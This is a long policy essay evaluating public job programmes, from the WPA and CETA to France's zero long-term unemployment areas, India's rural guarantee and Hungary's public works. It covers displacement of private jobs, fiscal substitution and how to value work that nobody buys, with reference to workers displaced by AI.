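Most evaluations of public jobs measure whether participants later find regular work. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined more than 200 studies of employment programmes. Training tended to do little at first, partly because people on a course have less time to look for work, but its effects grew over two or three years. Public sector jobs had small or even negative effects on employment, both soon after the programme and years later.

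In *Contemporaneous and Post-Program Impacts of a Public Works Program*, Bertrand and colleagues (2017) followed young people in towns in Ivory Coast who had applied for seven months of public work at the minimum wage. A lottery decided who got in because there were more applicants than places. The programme raised earnings while it lasted but raised employment only slightly, because most of those who lost the lottery were working anyway, often for themselves. More than a year after it ended, participants had more savings than those who had lost the lottery, but they were no more likely to have a job and earned little more.

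Bertrand and colleagues found that the Ivorian programme raised participants' earnings by much less than it cost, which is a fair criticism of it. Applicants could find some kind of work without the programme, so much of the public wage replaced other earnings. As in Addis Ababa, cash would have left participants free to keep their existing work.

But a study that stops after a year or two can miss important benefits. The Civilian Conservation Corps, a New Deal agency, housed and fed young men in camps while they planted trees and built parks. *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (Aizer and colleagues, 2024) linked the records of men who joined to later censuses, social security files and death certificates. Men who served longer did no better in employment or wages soon afterwards than those who served for less time, but they earned more over their lifetimes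 and lived longer.

Length of service was not randomly assigned, and the men who stayed longer may have been healthier or more determined to begin with, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial. The Corps also gave hungry young men regular meals and medical care, so a programme that hires 50-year-old office workers is unlikely to produce the same gain. The evidence still shows that a public job can do participants a great deal of good even if it does little for their employment over the next few years.

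The results also vary with who takes part. Kasy and Lehner cite a review of recent American trials of subsidised jobs that found some gains in later employment, mainly among the most disadvantaged participants. This supports the 1966 commission's back-of-the-queue argument. A few months in a public job can help people whom employers have always rejected show that they turn up for work, but people with a good work record gain little because they have already shown this.

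### What to measure when regular jobs disappear

Judging a public job by whether participants move into regular work is sensible when regular jobs are available. A public job that keeps people from looking for better work harms them, and it wastes money on those who would soon have left unemployment anyway. But if automation has eliminated those regular jobs, few people in either the programme or the comparison group will find one, however good the programme is.

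Kasy and Lehner argue that later employment was the wrong test for their pilot because the pilot aimed to improve participants' lives rather than move them into other jobs. Researchers at the University of Vienna who interviewed the participants identified three types. The first had health problems or broken careers and had given up hope of stable work elsewhere. The second were eager to find another job. The third had also given up hope, after a serious setback in their lives, and saw the guaranteed job as something fulfilling to do before retirement. Later employment is a good measure of the pilot's success only for the second type.

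Letting the people who run a programme choose how it is judged is risky, because the manager of a bad one could claim that regular jobs had disappeared. A comparison group helps to check that claim. In towns without the guarantee, people like those in the Austrian pilot spent only 17% of the next three and a half years in work, and some of that work was subsidised. Few participants, then, would have missed out on a regular job by joining the pilot. If most of a comparison group found work within a year and a guarantee's participants did not, the guarantee would have held them back.

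Where the comparison group does not find work, researchers need to measure how people live during the programme. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) distinguish several kinds of wellbeing that do not always change together. Losing a job greatly reduces people's life satisfaction, for example, but often has much less effect on how they feel from day to day. A survey of mood alone could therefore miss most of the harm of unemployment, and most of the benefit of a job that relieved it.

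Chan and colleagues find that retired people generally do well if they chose to retire. Unemployed people can also become happier when they reach retirement age, even though their income and routine stay the same. This supports Korinek and Juelfs's suggestion that some of the harm of unemployment comes from how others regard the unemployed. Guaranteed jobs could relieve that harm, but if millions of people stopped working at the same time, attitudes might change, and the jobs would then benefit those who took them less.

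The Austrian pilot lasted three and a half years and the camp job eight weeks, too short to show how people change when they expect a public job for life. In most Gulf states, the government employed over 60% of working citizens in 2001. Chan and colleagues find that such permanent public jobs can sustain high wellbeing, but also lead people to hold out for higher pay before accepting private work and make them dependent on the state's ability to keep paying. A trial for workers displaced by AI would need to follow them for a decade, with one group in guaranteed jobs and another receiving the same money without a job.

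## Records of large programmes: competition with private firms and regular public staff

The Austrian pilot employed too few people to do much harm to anyone else's business. A programme with hundreds of thousands of workers could take customers or workers from private firms, or replace regular public staff. Suppose a town pays a public crew to repair roofs:

| What the crew takes | What happens | How it appears in the records |
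|---|---|---|
| Customers | Residents stop paying a local roofer, who lays off a worker | Private jobs fall, and private pay falls or stays the same |
| Workers | One of the roofer's workers leaves to join the crew | Private jobs fall, but private pay rises |
| Regular public posts | The town stops replacing the caretakers who used to repair its own roofs | The town's payroll grows by less than the number of jobs the grant pays for |

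Economists call it fiscal substitution when a town uses a grant to pay staff it would have employed anyway. The grant then mainly frees up money in the town's budget. The town may use that money to cut taxes or expand another service, but few extra people get jobs.

Changes in private pay help to show whether private firms lost workers or customers. A roofer's labourer may have left for a better job on the public crew, or may have lost the job because the roofer ran out of customers.

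### The Works Progress Administration

President Roosevelt created the Works Progress Administration (WPA) in May 1935, when about a fifth of American workers had no regular job. Over eight years it employed about 8.5 million people, with a peak of about 3.3 million in late 1938. It was a public works programme with a budget fixed by Congress. Most jobs went to people whom relief officials had certified as poor, and a household could normally have only one WPA job. Even at its peak, the WPA employed only about a third of the Americans without regular work.

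Officials set the pay low enough that workers would want to leave when firms began hiring. The monthly "security wage" was higher than relief but lower than a full month's private earnings. At first it ranged from $19 for an unskilled labourer in the rural South to $94 for a professional in a large northern city, and it averaged a little over $50.

Building unions objected that a bricklayer who worked full time for the programme's monthly wage would undercut the union rate. The government agreed to pay the local hourly rate but cut hours to keep the monthly total the same. A bricklayer entitled to $75 a month at $1.25 an hour would work 60 hours. This protected the hourly pay of private bricklayers but made building sites harder to run, because skilled workers worked far fewer hours than the labourers alongside them. In 1939 Congress required most workers to work 130 hours a month, and made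 people leave the programme after 18 months in a row.

The WPA cost much more than direct relief, as Roosevelt's aides had warned him public projects would. Families on direct relief typically received less than $30 a month. The average WPA wage was nearly twice that, even before the cost of materials and supervision. Local governments sponsored the projects and paid roughly a fifth of the total cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Job Creation Programs of the Great Depression* explains that reformers hoped work would maintain people's skills as well as protect their self-respect.

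By the agency's own count, its workers built or improved about 650,000 miles of road, 125,000 public buildings and 850 airfields. Many of the women worked in sewing rooms that made clothes for families on relief. Smaller projects employed teachers, musicians and writers.

Private contractors objected to the WPA hiring and supervising building labourers itself. Another New Deal agency, the Public Works Administration, funded large projects that firms bid for, and the winning firm chose its own workers. Contractors argued that competitive bidding would give the public better work for less money, and that the government was taking business from firms that paid taxes.

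The WPA's head, Harry Hopkins, wanted to employ as many people from the relief rolls as he could, whereas a contractor would use machines and an experienced crew. With $1 million, a contractor who spent 30% on labour at $100 a month would employ 250 people for a year. A public agency that spent 75% on labour at $52 a month would employ about 1,200. The contractor may well build more, so the better choice depends on whether the government mainly wants buildings or jobs. The government generally sent construction projects costing more than $25,000 to the Public Works Administration first, which left many of the larger ones to contractors.

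Other critics called the WPA a "boondoggle" and joked about its workers leaning on their shovels. The word, a name for small handmade gadgets, had become famous in April 1935, when a New York inquiry into an earlier relief programme heard that relief money was paying for classes in making them.

The WPA could not easily satisfy both contractors and newspapers. When it built a school, a contractor could complain that a private firm should have had the work, but newspapers made fun of the projects that no contractor minded, such as raking leaves in a park.

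### The WPA's effect on private employment

Employers also complained that the WPA made it harder to find workers. In farming districts, officials closed some projects at harvest time, much as Indian states may now do. Economists have since tested this claim, with conflicting results.

The effect of relief jobs on private employment is hard to measure because the government sent more relief jobs to places with more unemployment. A simple comparison of counties would therefore make relief jobs appear to cause unemployment. Fleck (1999), in *The Marginal Effect of New Deal Relief Work on County-Level Unemployment Statistics*, used election data to deal with this problem. If two counties have equally weak economies, but one receives more relief jobs because its votes matter more to the administration, a difference in private employment between them is probably due to the relief jobs. This works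 only if the voting patterns had no other connection with employment. Using census data for 1937 and 1940, Fleck found no effect on private employment.

Neumann, Fishback and Kantor (2010), in *The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market*, instead followed 44 large cities over time and looked at what happened after relief spending rose:

| Period | Private employment | Private earnings |
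|---|---|---|
| First New Deal, 1933 to 1935 | Rose | Rose |
| Second New Deal, from 1935, including the WPA | Fell | Rose |

The results for the early relief programmes suggest that recipients' spending created work for private firms. After 1935, private jobs fell and earnings rose, as one would expect if the WPA drew workers away from private firms. If it had mainly taken the firms' customers, earnings should have fallen or stayed the same.

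The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Neumann and colleagues traced changes soon after spending rose in large cities, while Fleck compared employment levels across all kinds of counties. A WPA project might take workers from private firms at first and later create private jobs as its workers spent their wages, so the effects could roughly cancel out in Fleck's comparison. Rural counties with few private employers may also have had fewer private jobs to lose.

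The change after 1935 may reflect the recovery as well as the WPA's design. In 1933 a relief worker usually had no private job to turn down, but by 1936 firms were hiring again. Workers also had reason to hesitate before leaving the WPA for a private job that might last only a few weeks, because they could not be sure of getting back in. Under a true job guarantee, workers could return when the private job ended.

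Neumann and colleagues found that the timing of the spending was also consistent with claims that the Roosevelt administration used relief to influence elections. This makes Fleck's use of voting data more plausible, but it also suggests that officials could use any programme this way if they can increase its budget before an election.

### Public service jobs in the 1970s

The WPA ended in 1943, when the war economy needed workers. The federal government next funded public jobs on a large scale in the 1970s, mainly under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 (CETA). This time local governments and nonprofits did the hiring. Congress expanded the programme during the recession of 1974–75, and by 1978 it employed about 750,000 people.

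Local governments were short of money in those years, and some cities used CETA grants to rehire police officers and firefighters they had just laid off. This created jobs only if the cities would not otherwise have rehired them. The law forbade using the grants to replace local spending, but federal inspectors could not easily prove what a city would have done without the money.

Suppose a city has 1,000 staff and receives a grant to hire 100 more. A year later it employs 1,060 people, including those paid from the grant. The table shows how the estimate of fiscal substitution depends on how many people the city would have employed without the grant, which is unknown.

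| Staff the city would have had without the grant | Extra jobs | Fiscal substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 960 | 100 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 40% |
| 1,030 | 30 | 70% |

Economists estimated how many of the funded workers cities would have hired anyway, using past data on how local government employment responded to factors such as income and wages. In the best-known study, *The Fiscal Substitution Effect of Alternative Approaches to Public Service Employment Policy*, Johnson and Tomola (1977) estimated that this substitution reached close to 100% within about two years. On that estimate, the programme helped cities hire for a limited time and then became little more than a general subsidy.

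However, a small forecasting error could change such an estimate substantially. State and local governments had about 12 million staff in the mid-1970s, while the programme paid for perhaps 300,000. A forecast that was wrong by 1%, or 120,000 jobs, would raise or lower estimated substitution by 40 percentage points.

A team led by Richard Nathan at the Brookings Institution used a more direct method. Researchers who knew the local governments visited about 40 of them and judged what would have happened to the work without the grant. They counted a job as substitution if, for example, the city had moved an existing employee onto the federal payroll or given CETA workers a task it would otherwise have contracted out to a private firm. They counted it as a new job if it provided a new service or saved one the city would otherwise have cut. They estimated that only about one job in five was substitution.

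The Brookings figure may be too low, since the researchers relied partly on local officials, who had good reason not to admit breaking the rules. But it may also be lower because of a real improvement. Johnson and Tomola's data came from the programme's early years and from the jobs programme that preceded it. In 1976 Congress required most new jobs to be in short-term projects and reserved many of them for poor people who had been unemployed for a long time. A city could easily use a grant to pay an experienced clerk it already planned to hire, but it was less likely to have already planned a one-year project to insulate old people's homes.

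In 1978 Congress went further by limiting wages, restricting most participants to 18 months in the programme and tightening eligibility. These changes gave cities less reason to substitute programme workers for regular staff, but they also made the workers less useful. The permitted wage was now too low to hire an accountant or a police officer for most posts, and managers had to replace people soon after training them.

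Local governments gained most when CETA workers did essential work such as policing or rubbish collection, which was also the work those governments were most likely to have paid for themselves. The federal government could make sure the jobs were additional by restricting them to work the cities didn't urgently need, but the cities then had less reason to defend the programme. Newspapers had also reported waste and fraud. When President Reagan ended CETA's public jobs in 1981, few people objected.

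H.R. 10044 would face the same problem, because its grants could also pay for essential services. The Work Protection Administration could record each applicant's staffing and budget for several years before the grant and compare them with those of similar places that did not receive one. It would still struggle to detect substitution when a city most needed the money because its tax revenue was falling.

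### Displacement in Sweden

Sweden used subsidised jobs and training on an unusually large scale when unemployment rose sharply in the early 1990s. Dahlberg and Forslund (2005), in *Direct Displacement Effects of Labour Market Programmes*, compared employment across 250 municipalities between 1987 and 1996. They estimated that subsidised jobs displaced ordinary ones at a rate of about 65%, while training had no significant displacement effect.

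On this estimate, 100 subsidised jobs would eliminate about 65 ordinary jobs, so total employment would rise by only about 35. If the same were true of a $60,000 guaranteed job, each additional job would cost about $171,000. Training differs because a person in a classroom doesn't do work that an employer would otherwise pay someone for.

An older method would have produced a higher estimate. In an earlier version of the paper, Dahlberg and Forslund (1999) noted that most of the programmes drew people into the labour force. Previous researchers had measured ordinary employment as a share of the labour force, so this growth made displacement look larger than it was. Suppose a town has a labour force of 1,000 and 900 ordinary jobs. A programme then hires 50 people, half of whom had not been looking for work. The labour force grows to 1,025, so the share in ordinary jobs falls from 90% to about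 88%, even though no ordinary job has disappeared. A researcher who expected the share to stay at 90% would conclude that the programme had eliminated about 22 ordinary jobs.

In *Does active labour market policy work?*, Calmfors, Forslund and Hemström (2002) reviewed the wider Swedish research and also concluded that subsidised employment seemed to displace regular jobs. But the 65% figure should not be applied to every public job, because it combines several programmes, some of which placed people with ordinary employers who could use them in place of regular staff. In Germany, wage subsidies had the opposite effect. A guaranteed job looking after a neglected park would displace fewer workers than a free assistant in a shop, unless the council would otherwise have hired a gardener.

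### France's zero long-term unemployment areas

France has used legislation to try to prevent displacement. In 2016 its parliament approved an experiment proposed by the anti-poverty charity ATD Quart Monde, called *Territoires zéro chômeur de longue durée* ("zero long-term unemployment areas"). The scheme began in ten areas, most with 5,000 to 10,000 residents, and had spread to 83 by the end of 2024.

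People can volunteer if they have been out of work for more than a year despite looking for a job. A local committee of councillors, officials, employers and others checks their eligibility and helps them look for work. A nonprofit "employment enterprise" can then hire them on a permanent contract, without selecting among them, for as many hours as they choose. They usually earn the minimum wage. The enterprises employed 3,813 formerly long-term unemployed people in mid-2025. Some volunteers have had to wait for a place because few employees leave their permanent jobs.

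#### The rule against competition

The enterprises may not do work that competes with what is already available in the area. CNRS's *Territoire zéro chômeur de longue durée* (2026), a research brief, notes that this rule protects local public services as well as private firms, so it is also meant to prevent fiscal substitution.

No law lists the permitted activities. According to *L'expérimentation « Territoire zéro chômeur de longue durée »* (2025), a report by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, almost any activity could qualify in one place and break the rule against competition in another. In the western town of Mauléon, an employment enterprise makes wooden garden furniture because the local manufacturer wanted to stop and sold it the premises and machines. The same workshop could not open in a town where a furniture maker was still in business.

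The local committee decides whether the enterprise can take on an activity. One committee in the Lyon area uses roughly these rules:

| Is somebody already meeting the need? | Customers who can pay | Customers who can pay little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, fully | Not allowed | Does not arise |
| Yes, partly | Occasional work at the market price | Allowed |
| No, the activity is new to the area | Allowed, subject to later review | Allowed, subject to later review |

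The rule still allows a wide range of work. In the southern town of Lodève, employees repair bicycles and medical equipment, grow vegetables, make compost bins and take apart old windows. In Lyon, an enterprise trains its employees to advise neighbours in social housing about bedbugs and hires out steam cleaners. This service brings in half the enterprise's sales revenue. An ordinary pest-control firm may find it hard to copy, because tenants are more willing to admit a problem to someone who lives in the same kind of housing.

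Finding such work takes time, and some enterprises employ managers to search for it. If an enterprise shows that people will pay for a service and an ordinary firm starts to offer it, then under a strict reading of the rule, the enterprise must stop. But the government also wants the enterprises to depend less on subsidies, which they can hardly do if they have to give up their most profitable work. The Cour des comptes suggested letting them keep an activity that has become competitive in return for a smaller subsidy.

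The rule would be harder to apply to office workers who had lost their jobs to AI. A former bookkeeper could do the accounts of small shops and clubs, but the rule also covers firms elsewhere that already supply the area's residents, and an online AI service can supply every town in France. On a strict reading, the bookkeeper could then help only people who could not pay for the service or use it. Every area the auditors visited gave priority to helping residents who struggle with computers, but this work would use only a small part of a bookkeeper's training.

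#### Who pays for work that competes with nobody

The enterprises' sales came to €7.9 million in 2023, or about €4,800 for each subsidised full-time post. The Cour des comptes gives a lower figure, €2,516, but this appears to be an average per person employed, and many of those people work part time.

These sales did not cover the enterprises' operating costs other than wages. In the 2023 accounts of 62 enterprises, sales were €7.6 million and these costs were €10.8 million. Subsidies provided 85% of their operating income. Of the 13 enterprises that date from the first phase, only two made an operating profit in every year from 2021 to 2023.

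When sales are low, the value of the work has to come mostly from benefits that nobody pays for, including what the job does for the worker. The work can still be useful, because many customers pay less than a service is worth to them, or nothing at all. An old woman who gets help with her shopping may value it highly but be unable to afford it.

Other subsidised employers in France may sell more freely, and the government spends less on each of their jobs. The table uses the budget ministry's estimates for 2024, as the Cour des comptes reports them.

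| Type of employer | Public cost per full-time job | What it can sell |
|---|---|---|
| Employment enterprises in the zero unemployment areas | €27,093 | Only work that does not compete locally |
| Integration workshops | €23,458 | Sales of up to 30% of income |
| Adapted enterprises, for disabled workers | €18,186 | Goods and services on the ordinary market |
| Integration enterprises | €12,218 | Goods and services on the ordinary market |

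The cost per job falls as employers gain more freedom to compete. Competition rules are only part of the reason. Integration enterprises can also choose their staff and employ them for a limited time, whereas an employment enterprise has to adapt the work to whoever volunteers. Still, if two employers pay the same wages but one may not sell what customers are most willing to buy, that employer will need more money from taxpayers. Relaxing the rules would save public money, but some of the saving would come from sales that private firms lost.

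#### The cost per job

The scheme's founders expected it to pay for itself. ATD Quart Monde estimated that long-term unemployment cost the public about €16,000 to €19,000 per person a year in benefits, employment services, lost taxes and social problems. By that estimate, a job subsidy of €18,000 would add nothing to public spending.

This counts an average cost as a saving. When one person finds work, the state stops paying that person's benefits, but the employment office keeps its staff and building. In 2019, government inspectors instead estimated what participants would have received and paid in tax without the scheme. They found a gain to public finances of only about €5,000 per person a year, with €2,600 from lower benefits and €2,400 from higher taxes.

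The scheme's managers replied that 46% of the workers in the inspectors' sample were not registered with the employment service or the family benefits office, so information about them was missing. But if these workers had not been receiving benefits, hiring them would save the state little. The Cour des comptes thought the inspectors had gone too far in leaving out savings on health and social problems, but accepted that such savings are hard to measure.

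Public spending per full-time job also rose 38%, from €20,644 in 2017 to €28,526 in 2023, according to the Cour des comptes. A higher minimum wage, start-up grants for new posts and the running costs of the association that manages the fund all contributed. If each job still saves about €5,000, the net cost is roughly €23,500 a year. Puissat (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires sociales*, a report for the French Senate, cites a slightly lower gross figure of €26,600 from the scheme's scientific committee, which left out management costs and indirect subsidies.

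The Austrian pilot recovered a much larger share of its spending because most of its participants would otherwise have drawn unemployment benefit.

#### Results and complaints

An official evaluation of the scheme's first phase, published in 2021, found that participants' employment and wellbeing had improved but that the enterprises worked under severe constraints. The inspectors had criticised the first phase for hiring some people who did not need as much help. Puissat reports that the second phase reached people who faced major obstacles to finding work. About 62% had not completed the *baccalauréat*, the school-leaving exam, over a third were older than 50, and nearly a fifth had a recognised disability when they started.

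Some local employers complained of unfair competition, including for workers in trades that were short of staff. A prefect, the state's representative in a French department, told the auditors that people often made this complaint but rarely gave concrete examples. When a mayor showed employers the participants' CVs and asked whether they would have hired them, the employers said no. This suggests the enterprises hired few workers whom private firms wanted.

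The evidence comes from interviews rather than firms' sales or payrolls, so it cannot rule out modest displacement. The scheme is far smaller than CETA, hires people whom employers have usually rejected, and depends on committees that know their area well. The Cour des comptes concluded that only a limited number of areas could copy it, and favoured adding a few each year.

#### The law of November 2026

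The experiment was due to end on 30 June 2026, but parliament extended it to the end of the year and then made it permanent. The National Assembly passed the final text on 19 November by 258 votes to 3 (Mediatico, *Victoire pour Territoires zéro chômeur*, 2026). The law is dated 30 November, when the scheme covered 85 areas and about 4,000 workers (Le Média Social, *Territoires zéro chômeur*, 2026).

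The Assembly accepted the Senate's version unchanged, as the scheme's president notes (Grandguillaume, 2026, *La loi TZCLD enfin adoptée !*). The bill that Puissat's committee approved in June still required the enterprises' activities to add to those already in the area. It let existing areas continue through 2027 and 2028, with new funding arrangements for everyone from 2029.

The committee also removed the requirement that France's departments help pay for the jobs. Under the experiment, departments had to add at least 15% to the state's wage subsidy. They are responsible for the country's basic income support, so they save money when a recipient gets a job, but only about 37% of the people hired had been receiving it. The committee wanted each area's local authorities to negotiate their shares with the prefect and to be free to leave when a funding agreement ended.

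Making the scheme permanent in law doesn't guarantee its funding. Denis Prost, who wrote ATD Quart Monde's original cost estimate and is now the scheme's vice-president, warned in ASH's *TZCLD crée des dynamiques vertueuses* that 1,200 of the jobs could disappear unless the government secures the money. The enterprises could hardly replace it by selling more, because the law still bars them from most of the work that people already pay for.

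## Audits of the work done: useful output or make-work

France's employment enterprises sell little, so the case for them rests largely on work whose users pay little or nothing. Users also pay little or nothing for flood ditches, parks and home visits, so someone has to estimate what the work is worth.

*The Efficiency of Targeted Job Creation* (Kemper and Moss, 1977) distinguishes work that nobody needs from useful work that doesn't get done. Its examples are a crew that may work hard digging ditches and filling them in again, and a park crew that sleeps all day. Critics of the Works Progress Administration made both complaints, which call for a change of project in the first case and of supervisor in the second.

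### Pricing work that nobody buys

One way to value the output is to find out what a private firm would have charged for it. Researchers can pay a contractor to look at the finished job and name a price. They can also calculate a price from published production standards, which give the time and materials a normal worker needs for each task. Suppose a public crew paints the stairwells of a housing estate:

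| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Time for 10,000 square feet, at 200 an hour | 50 hours |
| Labour, at $30 an hour | $1,500 |
| Materials | $500 |
| Mark-up of 25% for equipment, overheads and profit | $500 |
| Price of a normal job | $2,500 |
| Deduction of 10% for a poor finish | −$250 |
| Estimated value | $2,250 |

The calculation doesn't include the hours the public crew actually took, so working slowly doesn't increase the measured value of its work. If the programme spent $4,500, it was half as efficient as a private firm, but that alone doesn't make the painting make-work. If $3,000 of that was wages, which cancel out in the make-work test, the real costs are the other $1,500 and the workers' time. If their time was worth $1,000, the benefits of working, to them and to others, need to exceed only $250.

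The price a contractor would charge can overstate the value of a bad project, because a firm would also charge for digging a ditch and filling it in. According to a U.S. Department of Labor study of work by students in Job Corps, a training programme for young people, the method assumes that somebody would have bought the output at that price and that the students took no work from anyone else. Prices also vary a great deal. Kemper and Moss found that small building-maintenance firms often entered the market with very low bids and later defaulted on their contracts, so a quote from one of them would be a poor guide.

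The amount users would pay is a better measure of whether they want the work, but it is harder to observe. The price a programme charges may understate that amount, because a subsidy covers the rest, or overstate it, because some customers pay extra to help disadvantaged workers. Neighbours may also benefit from a repaired house without paying anything.

Advocates of public jobs often argue that councils buy too few services, so an extra clinic or playground is worth more than it costs. Kemper and Moss accept that this can happen. That is a good reason to provide the playground, but the council could still hire a contractor if that were cheaper than using job-guarantee workers.

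Displacement changes the value of the output as well as the number of jobs. Suppose a contractor would charge $100 for a project, and somebody would have paid for 40% of the work anyway. Users gain nothing extra from that 40%, so society gains only what the displaced workers produce elsewhere, perhaps $20 if half of them stay idle. If users and their neighbours value the other 60% at $48, the project is worth $68 rather than $100. In a deep recession, when displaced workers find nothing else to do, it would be worth only $48.

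Inspection is the simplest check. An auditor can see whether a road exists and ask villagers whether they use it. However, an auditor who visits once, on a dry day, won't see that the road floods, and people tend to praise something they got for free. Inspection also works much better for roads and wells than for care, which leaves no physical result to examine.

### The Supported Work trial

The National Supported Work Demonstration ran in 15 places in the United States from 1975 to 1980. It was a limited programme of temporary jobs, not a job guarantee, and it was aimed at people whom almost nobody would hire:

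- women who had been on welfare for at least 30 of the previous 36 months and had no child under six
- people who had recently been in treatment for drug addiction
- people who had left prison within the past six months
- school dropouts aged 17 to 20, many of whom had a record of delinquency

Participants worked in crews of people with similar histories, and supervisors gradually raised their expectations for punctuality and output. *Analysis of Nine-Month Interviews for Supported Work* (Masters, Behrens and colleagues, 1977) reports that the program paid 78% of the market wage to encourage people to move on. Participants had to leave after 12 or 18 months. In the first five quarters, they spent about 39% of their hours on construction trades such as painting and demolition, and 40% on services such as cleaning.

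At ten of the sites, a lottery divided 6,616 applicants evenly between the programme and a control group. Researchers interviewed them for up to three years and counted the value of output, later earnings and any fall in crime as benefits. Where output had no market price, the researchers used what other suppliers would have charged. This choice mattered because in a New York pilot that used the same method, output had made up almost 80% of the benefits, and without that output, costs would have far exceeded benefits.

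The table combines the results in the Institute for Research on Poverty's *Supported Work* (1982) with the estimated shortfall for young people from the official benefit-cost study. The employment and earnings figures cover months 19 to 27 after entry for the women on welfare and months 28 to 36 for everyone else.

| Group | In work later: programme / control | Monthly earnings: programme / control | Benefits minus costs, per participant |
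|---|---|---|---|
| Women on welfare | 49% / 41% | $243 / $166 | +$8,000 |
| Former addicts | 64% / 54% | $326 / $224 | +$4,000 |
| Former prisoners | 59% / 58% | $367 / $304 | Unclear |
| Young dropouts | 75% / 66% | $301 / $343 | −$1,500 |

The differences for former prisoners and young dropouts could easily be due to chance. Among former addicts, 35% of those in the programme were arrested within three years, compared with 53% of the control group, and the fall in crime accounts for part of their gain.

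For the women, most of the benefit came from higher earnings after the programme, and the $8,000 depends on a forecast that those gains would last. The young people earned no more afterwards, so their result is the closest test of whether the work paid for itself. The benefits fell short of the costs by $1,500 per person, which suggests that the work was worth a good deal but less than it cost. A painting job that is worth less than it costs can therefore still be worth funding if the person doing it benefits afterwards.

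Results also varied by age. The women aged 36 to 44 gained more than younger women, and former prisoners over 35 were arrested less often than similar people in the control group. Older participants may have been readier to change, though employment programmes usually focus on the young because they have more working years ahead.

#### What the crews did well

Early case studies of 11 projects suggested that crews came closest to private firms' efficiency in simple, labour-intensive work such as painting and maintenance. Shops did worse, and so did manufacturing, mainly during start-up. Workers had to redo retreaded tyres and refinished furniture. Library jobs were difficult for people who read poorly, and some projects lacked anyone with a driving licence. Kemper and Moss warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few projects, but the pattern is plausible because a beginner can do less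 damage when painting than when retreading tyres.

Output improved markedly after the first months. An audit of a new programme can therefore underrate it, and a programme that starts up for each recession will spend much of its time in the costly early phase. Supported Work also required workers to leave at about the time they became productive, so it lost its best people.

Some local managers hoped to fund their programmes entirely from sales. *Setting Up Shop* (Shapiro, 1981) reports that sales covered 25% of operating costs in 1980, and about 35% at the most efficient sites. Programmes run by businessmen did not do substantially better. The manager with the most relevant business experience valued paying customers mainly because they made the work realistic. A customer who can refuse to pay for a badly painted wall gives the crew a reason to paint it properly, even if the payment covers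 only part of the cost.

### India's roads, wells and ponds

India's rural guarantee has produced far more to inspect. In Maharashtra, officials approved 2.57 million projects in the five financial years to March 2024. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Execution of Works* gives their status in March 2025:

| Year of approval | Completed | Started but unfinished | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|
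| 2019–20 | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| 2020–21 | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| 2021–22 | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| 2022–23 | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| 2023–24 | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| All five years | 53% | 20% | 28% |

The overall completion rate of 53% makes the scheme look worse than it was, because many of the later projects had barely had time to finish. The 61% rate for 2021–22 is a fairer cause for concern, since those projects should all have been complete under the three-year limit.

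Unfinished projects had absorbed 44% of the money spent on projects approved over the five years. Much of that spending may still produce something useful, but only once the projects are finished. At the start of 2023–24 the state had about 504,000 unfinished projects, yet it opened 444,000 new ones during the year. A new project provides work quickly, whereas finishing an old one may require cement that nobody has paid for. In October 2024 the state owed 5.4 billion rupees for materials, skilled labour and taxes. Some projects were physically complete but still listed as unfinished because their bills had not been paid.

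The auditors also visited 336 projects. They found a road with 100 of its 410 metres under a river, a well whose wall had collapsed within 15 months and a silkworm shed with no silkworms. At one site, labourers had cleared weeds for a farm road, but there was no money for materials and the weeds grew back. These cases do not show how common such faults were, because the auditors selected them as examples of faults.

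A survey of users, *MGNREGA Works and their impacts* (Narayanan, Ranaware and colleagues, 2014), was much more favourable. It examined more than 4,000 projects in 100 villages in the same state. About 87% existed and functioned, and roughly nine in ten users considered them at least somewhat useful. Projects on private land scored better than those on common land, as did projects that users felt they had helped to choose.

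The audit and the survey are compatible, because one farmer can be glad of a free well while another waits years for one. Neither the audit nor the survey shows whether the wells were worth their cost, since something free can easily qualify as "somewhat useful".

Job programmes can also run short of useful projects. Pankaj and Bhattacharya report that in one block of 73 villages in Punjab, only 23 had any common land, 93 acres in all. Nationally, the share of projects that benefited individual households rose from 20% to about 38% within a few years. Owners have good reason to look after a pond on their own land, which helps to explain the better ratings. But the public then pays to improve private property, and labourers who own no land get only the wages.

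### Argentina's programme for household heads

Argentina created Plan Jefes y Jefas in 2002, when the economy had collapsed and more than a fifth of the workforce was unemployed. The programme paid 150 pesos a month, about $50, to unemployed household heads with dependent children, who had to do at least 20 hours a week of community work, training or similar activity. It grew to about two million participants within a year. Municipalities and community groups ran soup kitchens, nurseries, vegetable gardens and small building projects.

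Tcherneva, who studied the programme closely and helped develop the proposal that partly inspired it, argues that its projects met real local needs. She blames the weaknesses of such programmes on low and temporary funding rather than on shirking or make-work. The government later reformed the plan and steered women towards cash payments, though she reports that the women preferred the jobs.

That preference is good evidence that the women valued the work. It is weaker evidence about the soup kitchens themselves, because a person can value getting out of the house and being needed even if the project is badly run. A list of projects also doesn't show how much work people did at each one. Critics complained that officials checked attendance poorly and that local politicians and protest groups used places in the program to reward supporters.

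The World Bank economists Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion found that many participants did not meet the entry rules, and that about half would otherwise have been outside the labour force rather than unemployed. Most participants were women, and many were raising children, so even a useful project had to produce enough to justify taking them away from that work. A nursery in which some mothers looked after the children of others could do this more easily than street sweeping.

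### Hungary's public works

Hungary greatly expanded its public works after 2010. In 2015 and 2016 they employed more than 200,000 people in an average month, about one in twenty Hungarians with a job. Workers cleared ditches and illegal dumps, maintained roads and grew vegetables. Contracts typically lasted up to a year, and local councils did much of the hiring.

The pay was above welfare benefits but below the minimum wage. It fell from about three-quarters of the minimum wage in 2012 to half ten years later. Low pay should have kept out anyone with a better option, but the scheme was also workfare, so people might have accepted a place only to avoid losing their benefits.

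This gave mayors great power in villages with few other employers, because they could influence who got work, who got the pleasant jobs and whose contract continued. The political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young documented how local politicians used access to public works, and the threat of losing it, to win votes. Roma were especially vulnerable to this pressure because many lived in poor villages and private employers often refused to hire them.

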